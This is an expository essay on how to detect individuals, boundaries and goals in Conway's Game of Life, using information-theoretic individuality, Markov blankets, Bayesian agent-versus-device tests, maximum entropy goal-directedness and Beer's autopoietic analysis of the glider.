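Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, start from the idea that an individual carries information from its past into its future. Let S<sub>n</sub> be the state of a candidate system at tick n, and E<sub>n</sub> the state of everything else. The notation I(X; Y | Z) means the information that X and Y share once we already know Z. Three quantities matter here:

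A* = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; S<sub>n</sub>)

A = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; S<sub>n</sub> | E<sub>n</sub>)

nC = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; E<sub>n</sub> | S<sub>n</sub>).

A* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. A counts only what the system adds to a prediction from its surroundings. The last quantity, non-closure, is what the surroundings add to a prediction from the system. A system made of one cell, with one other cell as its surroundings, shows how the three can differ:

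| Behaviour of the cell | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes; the other cell is an independent coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never changes; the other cell is always in the same state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips if the other cell, an independent coin toss, is on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, either cell alone predicts the system's future perfectly. This shared information counts towards the system under A* and towards the surroundings under A. Krakauer and colleagues call the difference A* − A non-trivial closure. It is high when a system carries information about its surroundings and needs no new information from them. In the third row, neither cell predicts anything alone, but together they determine the system's future.

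Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by starting with a small set of variables and adding more as long as autonomy (A* or A) rises. They also show that neither measure can fall as the system grows, which is a problem. In the first row of the table, suppose the second cell never changes either. Adding it raises A* from 1 bit to 2, although the cells are unrelated. Their second test requires non-closure to fall at the same time. Non-closure is already zero here, so this test correctly keeps the cells apart.

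*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the theory to model ecosystems but states the criterion differently. A subsystem counts as an individual if it predicts its future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. A* and A can't score this as they stand, because an addition never lowers them. The number of candidates is another obstacle. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2<sup>n</sup> − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and its surroundings, which is about 563 trillion for a 7 by 7 patch of Life.

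We can calculate the measures for some Life patterns in an otherwise empty grid. If coin tosses set the four cells of a 2 by 2 square, 5 of the 16 settings become a block and the other 11 die. The square's next state therefore carries about 0.90 bits about its first state, as does every later state, so a block scores well. If one coin toss decides whether another square starts empty or with a glider in it, the square's state initially carries 1 bit about how it started, but none after 12 ticks, because by then the square is empty either way. The glider scores badly because the candidates are fixed sets of variables, which is the problem Biehl identified.

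For an eater, the result depends on the set of runs we consider. If a coin toss decides whether the eater is present, its cells still carry that bit after it has consumed a glider. If every run contains the eater, its state after consuming each glider is certain and both measures of autonomy are zero, as effective information was for an ideal optimiser.

The journal version, *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), treats individuality as a matter of degree. Individuals can contain other individuals, and they don't need a membrane. This account applies to ant colonies and microbial mats, as intended. It also applies to the cell in the first row of the table, which has the maximum autonomy possible for one bit.

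### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the boundary itself. A Markov blanket divides all the variables into four groups:

- internal variables, which belong to the system's interior;
- sensory variables, through which the surroundings affect the interior;
- active variables, through which the interior affects the surroundings;
- external variables, which are everything else.

The sensory and active variables make up the blanket. If we know their values, the interior and the surroundings give us no further information about each other:

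p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later made it part of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of things that persist. In that theory, the blanket is the boundary between a thing and its environment.

In a cellular automaton, any patch of cells can have a blanket. Suppose the starting cells of a Life grid are set by coin tosses, and a ring two cells wide surrounds a patch. The ring's inner layer doesn't touch the outside and its outer layer doesn't touch the patch, so once we know the ring's complete history, knowing what happened inside it doesn't help us work out what happened outside. One layer isn't enough in general. Under rule 90, for example, a cell is off after a step only if its two neighbours were in the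 same state before it, so knowing the cell's history links the neighbours' states. The two-layer argument works whatever the patch contains, so half an eater with some empty cells beside it can have a blanket, just as a glider, a block or a whole eater can.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), who support the free energy principle, concede in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that a Markov blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". They define an object's type by how its blanket behaves, not by the blanket's existence, so two objects are of the same type if their boundaries have the same statistics over time, whatever happens inside them.

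Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a statistical model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world, and object that results about the first don't establish the second. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that we can read the whole theory as a modelling tool. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two readings. Treating blankets as a tool is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means the grid alone can't determine an agent's boundary, because someone still has to decide which of the many blankets is worth modelling.

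A different objection concerns things that move or, like a flame or an organism, keep replacing their matter. No fixed set of variables can be their blanket. Beck and Ramstead answer this with an algorithm that labels each element as interior, boundary or environment and lets the labels change over time. They report that it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaos) and a simulated cell. A method of this kind could follow a glider. But the algorithm handled the cell in the same way as the other three, which are not agents by any ordinary standard.

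Real boundaries also leak, since a completely sealed agent could not learn or communicate. The usual reply is to tolerate a small amount of leftover information between inside and outside. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites proofs that, with this weaker definition, the chance of finding a blanket approaches certainty as the number of variables grows, and suggests that such blankets might suit candle flames. The weaker definition preserves the claim that organisms have blankets, but it also gives one to nearly everything else.

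Some versions of the theory apply the condition to a system's long-run probabilities instead of its history, which makes blankets much harder to find. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a system can have the right pattern of connections and still lack a blanket of this kind. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) makes the same point in its title. Living things are out of equilibrium, so these versions may fail to give them the boundaries we want to identify.

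### Searching unlabelled data for agents

Unsupervised agent discovery tries to find blankets in a table of numbers, with no labels to show which numbers belong together. A working program carries out these steps:

1. Remove variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, putting variables together if they share a lot of information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak of up to ε bits.
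4. If the tests fail, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and all others as external.

The program's developer tried it on simulated data from simple controllers in a shared environment. The program soon merged controllers that shared resources or otherwise interacted into a single agent. This follows from the test, because two things that affect each other directly aren't independent. But most agents of interest do affect each other. Raising ε would keep more of them separate but also accept more clusters with no real boundary.

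The program also merged agents that behaved identically. Several solar panels that were far apart but responded in the same way to the same sunlight counted as one agent and passed the blanket test. The program needed a lot of data and tended to mislabel variables that rarely changed. The developer proposes a later stage that would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agents' goals from their behaviour, but the program can find the clusters without it.

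This program would do badly on raw Life cells. It would discard a block at the first step, because the block's cells never change. It might also discard an eater, unless gliders arrived often, in which case it would be liable to merge the eater with the gliders. For a glider, it could at best find the track of cells the glider passes through. The developer suggests replacing raw variables with features that stay the same as an agent moves. That may well be right, but finding those features is most of the original problem.

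As the solar panels illustrate, we cannot tell from observation alone that two perfect copies are two things. We would have to shade one panel and see whether the other responded. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) builds a theory of individuals in cellular automata on this kind of experiment. We overwrite the contents of a region and later look for traces of the change. A later region continues the first one if a short program can locate it and its contents reveal what we wrote. Two regions are separate if changes to one leave almost no trace in the other.

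This method can follow an individual that moves or replaces its parts, and can also record that one individual has become two. Doubrovinski's main example is a parity rule on a square grid, where a cell turns on if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are on. A pattern q cells on a side splits into four individuals by tick q, and all four are exact copies of the original at every tick that is a power of two and at least q.

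Self-repair is again a handicap, because following an individual by the traces of past changes works worst for the individuals that are best at undoing them. We can write any pattern into the four cells of a block in an otherwise empty grid, and the next tick will leave either a block or nothing. Only the 0.90 bits calculated earlier survive from the 4 bits in a random change. An eater that recovers from a collision likewise erases the evidence of what hit it.

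Doubrovinski considers regions of every size at once, so individuals can contain smaller individuals. A further test marks the sizes that stand out in this nested structure, without deciding what counts as an individual. Changes inside a region should reach its descendant in full, and changes to a collar of cells around the region should have almost no effect on the descendant. A size stands out if regions of that size keep passing the test for a long time. Under the parity rule, regions of the same shape always get the same result. For a 4 by 4 square, whatever it contains, a collar one cell wide leaks no information into the descendant at ticks 8, 16, 24 and 32, and up to 12 bits at other ticks. Doubrovinski concludes that the test needs a rule under which patterns can have self-repairing membranes, an idea close to theories of self-production. Nobody has yet constructed a rule in which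 the test provably picks out exactly the regions inside such membranes.

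## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Once we have drawn a boundary around a pattern, we can record what reaches it from outside and how it responds. We can then try many possible goals and keep the one that predicts the responses best. This would be progress, because most tests so far began with a target that someone had named, as long as the goal we keep isn't just a product of the list we chose to try.

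### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a system. From the physical stance, we apply the underlying law, which in Life means updating every cell. From the design stance, we rely on what the parts normally do, for example that eaters destroy gliders. From the intentional stance, we assume the system has certain beliefs and goals and predict that it will act rationally on them.

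Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, which lists every dot separately. Suppose a lone glider travels for 300 ticks across an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells. A bit map of the whole history takes about 3 million bits. If we already know Life's rule and the glider's 16 possible forms, about 18 bits are enough to give its starting position and form, and the rest of the history follows. The glider is therefore a real pattern, but this description contains no goal, and adding one wouldn't shorten it.

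Attributing a goal is much more useful for Dennett's chess-playing pattern. It mainly reduces the computation needed for prediction, since the starting state and the rule already determine every later state. A prediction based on the goal is less reliable than the full calculation, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves, which still provides 3.3 bits of information per move. The observer also needs to know which streams of gliders represent which moves.

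This account allows a system to have more than one real goal. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a person will do. They interpret her beliefs and desires differently, and each treats occasional failed predictions as noise. Both can make money in the long run while disagreeing about important cases, and Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. Not every interpretation is acceptable, however, and he points out that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

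### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by the function it optimises, and work out its outputs from that. For each type of description they take a weighted average over many candidates. Let M<sub>d</sub> be the probability that the average device gives to the observed outputs, and M<sub>g</sub> the probability that the average agent gives to them. If the two types are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

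P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

The agents can make mistakes. Each one picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over possible values of ε.

A falling stone is better described as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. In Orseau and colleagues' third example, a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo can choose strong moves without searching ahead. The network is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

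The test uses a small grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The agents know the whole map and have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The devices respond only to the type of cell in front of them and their own last move. With four possible moves in each of 24 situations, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

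| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
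| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

These verdicts agree with common sense, but they depend on which candidates are compared. The triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid walls, a goal that wasn't on the list. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the calculation allowed agents to switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent score rises to 92.1, which is worse than the device score. In the random case, choosing each move with a fair four-sided die would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method can't be used to reach this conclusion because it assumes everything is an agent or a device.

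### Eight moves and sixteen goals

Suppose a pattern makes eight moves, each to the left or the right, and goes right every time. One possible explanation is that it has one of 16 equally likely goals, each of which prescribes a different series of eight moves. Only one of these goals prescribes going right every time. Another possible explanation is that the pattern is a device with one of four equally likely routines: always left, always right, alternating starting with left, or alternating starting with right.

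| Explanation | Probability of eight moves to the right |
|---|---|
| A coin toss decides each move | 1/256 |
| An agent has one of the 16 goals | 1/16 |
| A device follows one of the four routines | 1/4 |

If all three explanations start out equally likely, the agent ends up 16 times as likely as the coin but only a quarter as likely as the device. Someone who compared the agent only with the coin would conclude they had found a goal.

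The agent hypothesis does better if the moves are irregular. Suppose they were right, right, left, right, left, left, left, right, and one of the 16 goals prescribed that series, perhaps because it was the quickest way through some obstacles. None of the four routines fits, so the agent hypothesis is clearly the better explanation. A goal is worth assuming when the moves are complicated but a simple goal accounts for them.

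The glider is like the first case. If it takes eight steps south-east, the probability of that path is 1 in 65,536 for random steps in the four diagonal directions, 1/16 for an agent with one of 16 goals, and 1/4 for a device that repeats one of the four steps for ever. The path again favours the device over the agent by 4 to 1. A million more steps across an empty grid wouldn't change this ratio, because the agent and device explanations both predict every further step with certainty.

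Only a disturbance can separate the goal from Life's rule as explanations of the glider's motion, as with the two readings of "heading south-east". If a collision sends the glider south-west, the goal of going south-east gives the wrong prediction at every later step. We could still describe the glider as an agent by letting it switch goals, as Orseau and colleagues do, with a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But a switch accounts for the new direction only after the collision, whereas Life's rule predicts it from the debris in the glider's path.

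MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that Caspar Oesterheld combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem for cellular automata in 2016, but did not specify how an agent with a given goal would behave. In these examples, the inferred goal depends mostly on that specification.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a continuous score in place of a choice between two categories. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function helps to predict its decisions. For this they need a model of imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond that level of success. With a single decision, this policy chooses each action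 with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is zero the choice is completely random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the advantage of the best such model over random guessing:

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>m</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log m(D | observations) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ].

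Here π is the system's actual policy, m ranges over the model policies for the utility function U, D ranges over the decisions, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options in decision D. E<sub>π</sub> is the average when the system follows π.

MacDermott and colleagues use the running example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success. They suggest giving its score a negative sign if we want to distinguish the two.

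The score doesn't change if we multiply the utility by a non-zero constant or add a constant to it. It is zero if the decisions can't affect the utility.

When the utility function is unknown, they calculate the score for every function in some class and keep the highest:

MEG<sub>class</sub>(π) = max<sub>U in class</sub> MEG<sub>U</sub>(π).

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row, and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. For the unknown version, they searched for the best utility function with a small neural network that assigned a value to each square. In one experiment they enlarged the goal and measured a policy that was optimal for each size:

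| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with the reward unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies succeed by accident. The other score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better. The method therefore inferred a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for. In the first row, the search found a worse fit than the true reward, even though the network could probably have represented the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the result of such a search as a lower bound.

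In the other experiment, the policy took more and more random moves. With the reward unknown, the score fell from 26.1 at ε = 0.1 to 2.9 at ε = 0.5 and 0.09 at ε = 0.9. The score for the true reward was only 2.4 even at ε = 0.1, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. This may be because the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, while these policies were as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

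One of their theorems creates a difficulty for cellular automata. Suppose that once we know some intermediate variables S, the decisions tell us nothing more about the later variables T. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T, if we allow every utility function over each. In an automaton, the state of the whole grid one tick after the last decision determines every later state. So a pattern that scores highly for the state of the grid after 1,000 ticks scores at least as highly for its state one tick after the last decision, and we can't tell from the score which state is the goal and which is a means to it.

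### Goals that fit everything

The easiest way to attribute a goal to any system is to use a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because whatever the system does is then optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. There, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every series of decisions.

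A constant utility is harmless if we require goals to predict behaviour. It makes all actions equally good, so the model chooses at random and MEG is zero. It is a bigger problem for a theory that requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) demonstrates with its own framework.

A "teleo-environment" is an imagined environment that combines a goal and a set of beliefs in one object. It responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't observe. We may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's behaviour gives the greatest possible chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

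Every system has at least one such interpretation, possibly a trivial one. McGregor and colleagues also show that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some teleo-environment exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything else. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those is optimal too, so random behaviour is never the only optimum. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

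Life is deterministic, so the theorem applies equally to a glider, a block and a chess player once we have chosen the pattern's inputs and outputs. McGregor and colleagues call it a "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. They doubt it would ever be useful to say that a system believes it must do exactly what it does, but their framework cannot rank such a belief below a sensible one.

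Their framework also shows that goals and beliefs depend closely on each other. Suppose that nine times out of ten, an agent's first move succeeds and puts it in environment X. Otherwise, the move fails and puts it in environment Y. The agent can't tell which has happened, and must now choose between action A, which succeeds only in X, and action B, which succeeds only in Y. It should always choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't yet succeeded. If we inferred its beliefs from its actions, we might conclude that it was certain of being in Y, although it is there only one time in ten. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering".

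We can't read a system's goal directly from its actions if we don't know what it believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that any mismatch between an agent's internal model and its world strictly limits what we can learn about its goals.

A very large class of utility functions causes the same trouble as a constant one, unless there is a penalty for choosing a goal to fit the data. Suppose we enlarge the list in the earlier example from 16 goals to 256, one for every possible series of eight moves. One goal now fits perfectly whatever the pattern does, and MEG reaches its maximum of 8 bits. The Bayesian calculation subtracts a penalty for picking one goal from the list. With 256 goals the penalty is 8 bits, so the agent does no better than the coin. With 16 goals it is 4 bits, which leaves a net gain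 of 4 bits, or 16 to 1.

MacDermott and colleagues prevent overfitting differently, by defining utility over variables that don't include actions. If actions were included, every deterministic policy would be maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions is easy with a mouse and some cheese but harder in a cellular automaton, where a pattern acts by changing cells that are also part of the outcome.

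Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, average over goals instead of choosing the best one. One version of their measure is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Xu and Rivera measure how goal-directed a policy π is with a ratio. The numerator is the probability of getting π by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and the denominator is the probability of getting π by drawing a policy at random. This requires choosing a distribution over goals but not naming a particular one. They trained classifiers on 10,000 random worlds with ten states each, in which staying put was always possible. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, and policies that did looked less goal-directed. This makes sense because, under a random reward, there is usually a better state to move to. A pattern whose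 goal was to remain exactly as it is would therefore tend to get a low score.

### What else the pattern could have done

All these calculations compare what a system did with what it might have done instead. The alternative is obvious for a mouse at a fork, but a pattern in Life has none because the rule allows only one next state. To create alternatives, someone has to overwrite cells, and the result depends on which cells they choose.

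Suppose a block is alone on the grid and its goal is that a block exists one tick later. We overwrite some of its cells and treat their state as the block's decision. If we turn off one cell, the other three restore it, but if we turn off the top two, the remaining two die.

| Cells treated as the decision | Options | Options that preserve the block | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | On, off | Both | 0 bits |
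| Top two cells, separately | Four combinations | Three | 0.42 bits |
| Top two cells, together | Both on, both off | One | 1 bit |

In all three rows, the block keeps its cells on. It scores zero in the first row because it repairs itself, so the decision can't affect the outcome. It gets the highest possible score in the last row only because we ignored the cases in which just one cell is off.

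We could instead treat the presence of a whole pattern as the decision. Suppose an approaching glider always has an eater in its path, where the only alternative is empty space. The eater's presence then scores 1 bit for the goal of removing the glider. But the eater didn't put itself there, so the score describes the engineer or search program that placed it.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that we can't calculate MEG from observations alone, because we need to be able to run different policies in an environment. In Life we can run anything we like, but someone still has to define the policies. The score also depends on the situations a system usually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they spend their time in different places as a result. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions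 might separate real goals from accidental ones, because real goals should still predict behaviour well when circumstances change.

### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use the example of a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. We also can't distinguish them if we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

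MEG is zero in the first case, and also in the second as long as both moves lead to the same utility. That seems right to me, because the behaviour contains no evidence about what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which first estimates what a system is capable of and then how fully it uses those capabilities on a task. This could help distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has a goal but can't reach it.

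Their argument about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger, and each of these goals can be divided further. Similarly, an eater might have the goal of removing gliders, removing gliders that arrive along one path, being alone, or keeping its shape. We can rule out some of these goals by sending different objects at the eater, but there will always be goals that imply the same behaviour in every situation we have tried and different behaviour in some other.

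Some goals can't be distinguished by any experiment. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49, although the two beliefs are true in the same circumstances. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating how a goal is represented from what it means. An observer who has only behaviour can at best recover the meaning, and should therefore report a set of goals that fit the behaviour equally well.

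Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that choose their moves simultaneously while each observes the other's decision. The causal diagram contains a loop, which the standard method can't handle. This loop can't occur in a cellular automaton, because influence takes at least one tick to travel between cells. The best move for one pattern may still depend on how the other would respond, and working that out soon takes a lot of computation.

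Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals have no unique internal signature. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted points into groups. It also doesn't directly contradict Xu and Rivera, who could partly distinguish language models trained on sparse feedback from those trained on dense feedback, because they used the models' internal activity instead of their weights. But it isn't clear that training on sparse feedback gives a model a goal.

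A more general objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. Similarly, nothing in an eater's seven cells represents a glider.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating many interacting agents and observing which behaviour emerges, without first assuming goals. We can already do this by running a cellular automaton, but that gives us more behaviour to interpret. They accept the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings, so they disagree much less than their title suggests.

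### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They start with four widely accepted conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

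The eater illustrates all four. We could draw its boundary around its on cells alone or include the off cells beside them. When a glider hits it, we could say that the eater destroys the glider, or that the collision is something that happens to the eater. We could say that its goal is to remove gliders, or apply a stricter principle that excludes anything so simple. And we could call it adaptive because it changes shape when a glider arrives, or non-adaptive because it always responds to the same glider in the same way.

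Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work. Their examples make a good case that we need some frame, but their claim that the choice is arbitrary is less convincing. They suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by predictive or explanatory power, and some frames would clearly do better than others by that standard. For example, a boundary that includes half an eater and half a distant block is unlikely to help anyone predict what happens next.

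*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes examining how a system processes information from its surroundings, and reserves agency for systems capable of the highest of three levels of processing.

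A fact can be relative to a frame and still be objective. Two people who use the same frame will measure the same velocity, and two observers who agree on the candidates, the probabilities and the boundary will calculate the same odds that a pattern is an agent. But physicists also have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and nobody has found such rules for agency. Until someone does, two observers with different frames may both be right about the eater and have no way to combine their results.

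### What the observer still has to supply

An observer can infer a goal without naming it in advance, but must first choose a class of hypotheses. In the example of the eight moves, the agent lost by 4 to 1 because the list of devices included "always right". If the list had left out the four routines and kept only the coin, the agent would have won by 16 to 1 on the same data.

The observer also needs a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the data arrive. If the goal that prescribes going right had a prior of 1/2 instead of 1/16, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of the agent over the device. Collecting more data corrects a bad prior only if the hypotheses make different predictions, which they never do for a glider on an empty grid.

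Orseau and colleagues consider a universal prior, which includes every computable device and favours those with short descriptions. This removes the need for a hand-picked list, but one of the devices is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never needs more than a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the interpreter. To avoid this, they suggest a prior that also penalises devices for long computations. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the computation used in planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. They propose to compensate by squaring the prior weight of each utility function, from 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of its description. Whether a pattern in Life counts as an agent then depends on the choice of these penalties, which Life's rule does not determine.

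Finally, the observer has to divide the cells into observations, actions and everything else. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with inputs and outputs, and McGregor and colleagues fix the sets of inputs and outputs at the start. The methods for finding individuals can identify a possible boundary, but the observer must still decide which changes at the boundary count as choices. For the block, that decision alone moved the score from zero to the maximum.

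## Goals that come from self-maintenance

A living cell falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself, so several theories of life hold that an agent's first goal is its own persistence. Varela (1997) argued that an organism's self-produced identity gives it a perspective from which interactions have significance, and that all meaning and value for living things begin there. If so, we could search a grid for patterns that maintain themselves, and each would already have a goal without an observer having to supply one.

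### Systems that produce themselves

Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called such systems autopoietic, meaning self-producing. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that makes the components that keep it running, and also builds and maintains its own boundary. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules that take part in those reactions and the membrane that holds the molecules together.

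A cell can replace its molecules and change its shape without ceasing to be a cell. Maturana and Varela therefore distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the particular parts it currently has. A system's "cognitive domain" is the set of interactions that may change its structure but leave its organisation intact, so even a bacterium has one. They call it cognitive because, in their view, a system can know something about its surroundings only by changing in response to them and surviving the change.

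The cognitive scientist Randall Beer first examined Life's glider in these terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*. Beer treats the glider as self-producing because its cells recreate their own arrangement every four ticks, and he counts the 17 off cells around its five on cells as its boundary.

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* uses the exhaustive test of the 24 cells just outside that boundary to map the whole domain. Of the 16,777,216 settings, 16,683,428 destroy the glider whichever of its two basic shapes it has at the time. Among the other 93,788, both shapes survive only 1,148. The rest destroy one shape but not the other. The survivable settings fall into six classes by their effect on the glider one tick later:

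| Shape before | Effect on the glider | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | None | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Keeps its direction but skips one step of its cycle | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Reverses, keeping its orientation | 8,192 |
| Wedge | Reverses, with a quarter turn | 34,816 |
| Rocket | None | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Turns onto another diagonal | 7,040 |

We can work out which cases belong to each class from Conway's rule. In the third row, for example, one off cell already has three on neighbours inside the glider, so it would normally turn on. The reversed glider needs that cell to stay off, so it survives only because a particular cell in the debris is on, which gives the off cell a fourth on neighbour.

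Most of these survivals are brief. When the rest of the grid starts empty and the debris evolves under Conway's rule, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 survivable settings leave a glider after two ticks, and 2,241, about one in 7,500 of all the settings, leave one after more than ten. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) extends the analysis to whole grids that are small enough and derives every "life" that a glider and its surroundings can have together.

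*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* describes the settings a glider survives as "good" for it and those that destroy it as "bad". Once we have defined a glider, which settings belong to each set is a fact about the grid. Calling one set good goes beyond that fact, because nothing in the calculation shows that the glider does anything to bring those settings about.

### Limits of survival without an outside standard

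Models of living things usually include a viability constraint, the limits within which the system stays alive. A modeller may simply declare that a simulated cell dies when some chemical falls below a chosen level. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul call such a limit extrinsic. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, they derive an intrinsic one for the glider from the processes that make it up.

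A process here is one application of Conway's rule to a 3 by 3 patch. It turns the central cell on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off. Beer and colleagues draw a link from one process to another whenever the result of the first helps make the second possible. For a glider in any surroundings it can survive, this gives a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. All but 32 of the processes help sustain others in the network. Those 32 produce cells that the glider leaves behind, which Beer and colleagues compare to waste.

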